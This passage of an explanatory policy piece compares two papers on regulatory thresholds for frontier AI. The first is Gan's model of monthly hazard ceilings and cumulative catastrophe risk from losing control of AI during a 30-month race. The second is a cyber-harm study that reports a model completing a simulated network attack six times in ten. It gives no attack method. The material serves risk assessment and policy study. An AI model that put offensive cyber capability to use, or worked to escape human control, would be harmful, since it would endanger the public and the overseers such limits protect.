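A company can obey a monthly ceiling and still run a very high total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77%, slightly more than the 75% at full speed.

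The total chance of catastrophe depends on how companies comply with the ceiling. In one of Gan's simulations, they develop AI as usual until they reach the ceiling, then slow down just enough to stay under it and move the spare research capacity into safety. The total chance is then 64.5%. With the same ceiling and the same productivity of safety research, it is about 2% if they put safety research first, as in the policy above.

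A regulator that set only a monthly ceiling could not reject the 64.5% outcome. It should therefore also limit total risk over the period, and Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would do this directly. That limit would still have to be achievable in the time available.

A ceiling in one country may also fail to reduce the world's risk. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if a rival keeps racing. The ceiling delays the leader mostly near the end of development, which gives the rival time to catch up when both have their most dangerous systems.

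### Evidence and thresholds in the two papers

On the central estimates, each of the main conclusions has a break-even threshold.

| Conclusion | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Public access to the AI model is unacceptable | The limit on added cyber harm is below $67.9 billion a year |
| Access for vetted customers is acceptable | The limit on added cyber harm is above $320 million a year |
| Companies can't make AI safe enough within 30 months | The ceiling on total hazard is below about 0.0024 a month |

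The best evidence in either paper is the simulated network attack, which Mythos Preview completed six times in ten and earlier models had never completed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete the attack under fixed test conditions, whatever the true cost of cybercrime. It doesn't use the dollar estimate to justify this proposal. For biological weapons, the researchers thought the evidence was too limited to propose any number.

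Gan's hazards are based on less evidence. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI, so he infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of outside risk assessments would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. He describes the resulting numbers as a scenario, not estimates.

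Other forecasters think the danger is much smaller, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. He finds that his feasibility conclusions hold at these lower probabilities, but only because he tightens the ceiling in proportion. If we lower the full-speed risk to 10% and keep the ceiling at 0.0492, the minimum time falls from 17 months to about six. Two people could therefore agree on the ceiling and still disagree about whether it requires a long delay.

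A stricter threshold also affects the two models differently. In the cyber model, a limit ten times lower means that the company may leave only a tenth as much exposure. In Gan's model, the same tightening adds about ten months to the minimum time, however strict the ceiling already was. An error in the assumed productivity of safety research can matter more. If research is only 57% as productive as he assumes, meeting even the original ceiling takes the full 30 months, as it would if the ceiling were 20 times stricter.

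A regulator considering a ceiling near 1% a month would therefore learn a lot from measuring how productive safety research is. A regulator considering a limit of $1 billion on cyber harm would learn much less from a more precise estimate of global cybercrime, because the harm from public access exceeds that limit across the whole range of estimates. Measuring how well companies vet their customers would be more useful, since that could change the decision.

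No measurement could show that $1 billion or 0.0492 a month is the right limit. The first figure comes from a law about single incidents, and the second from a guess about how quickly a rival country could catch up. If the rival needed two years instead of one, Gan's method would produce a stricter ceiling, even though people would be just as willing to risk a catastrophe.
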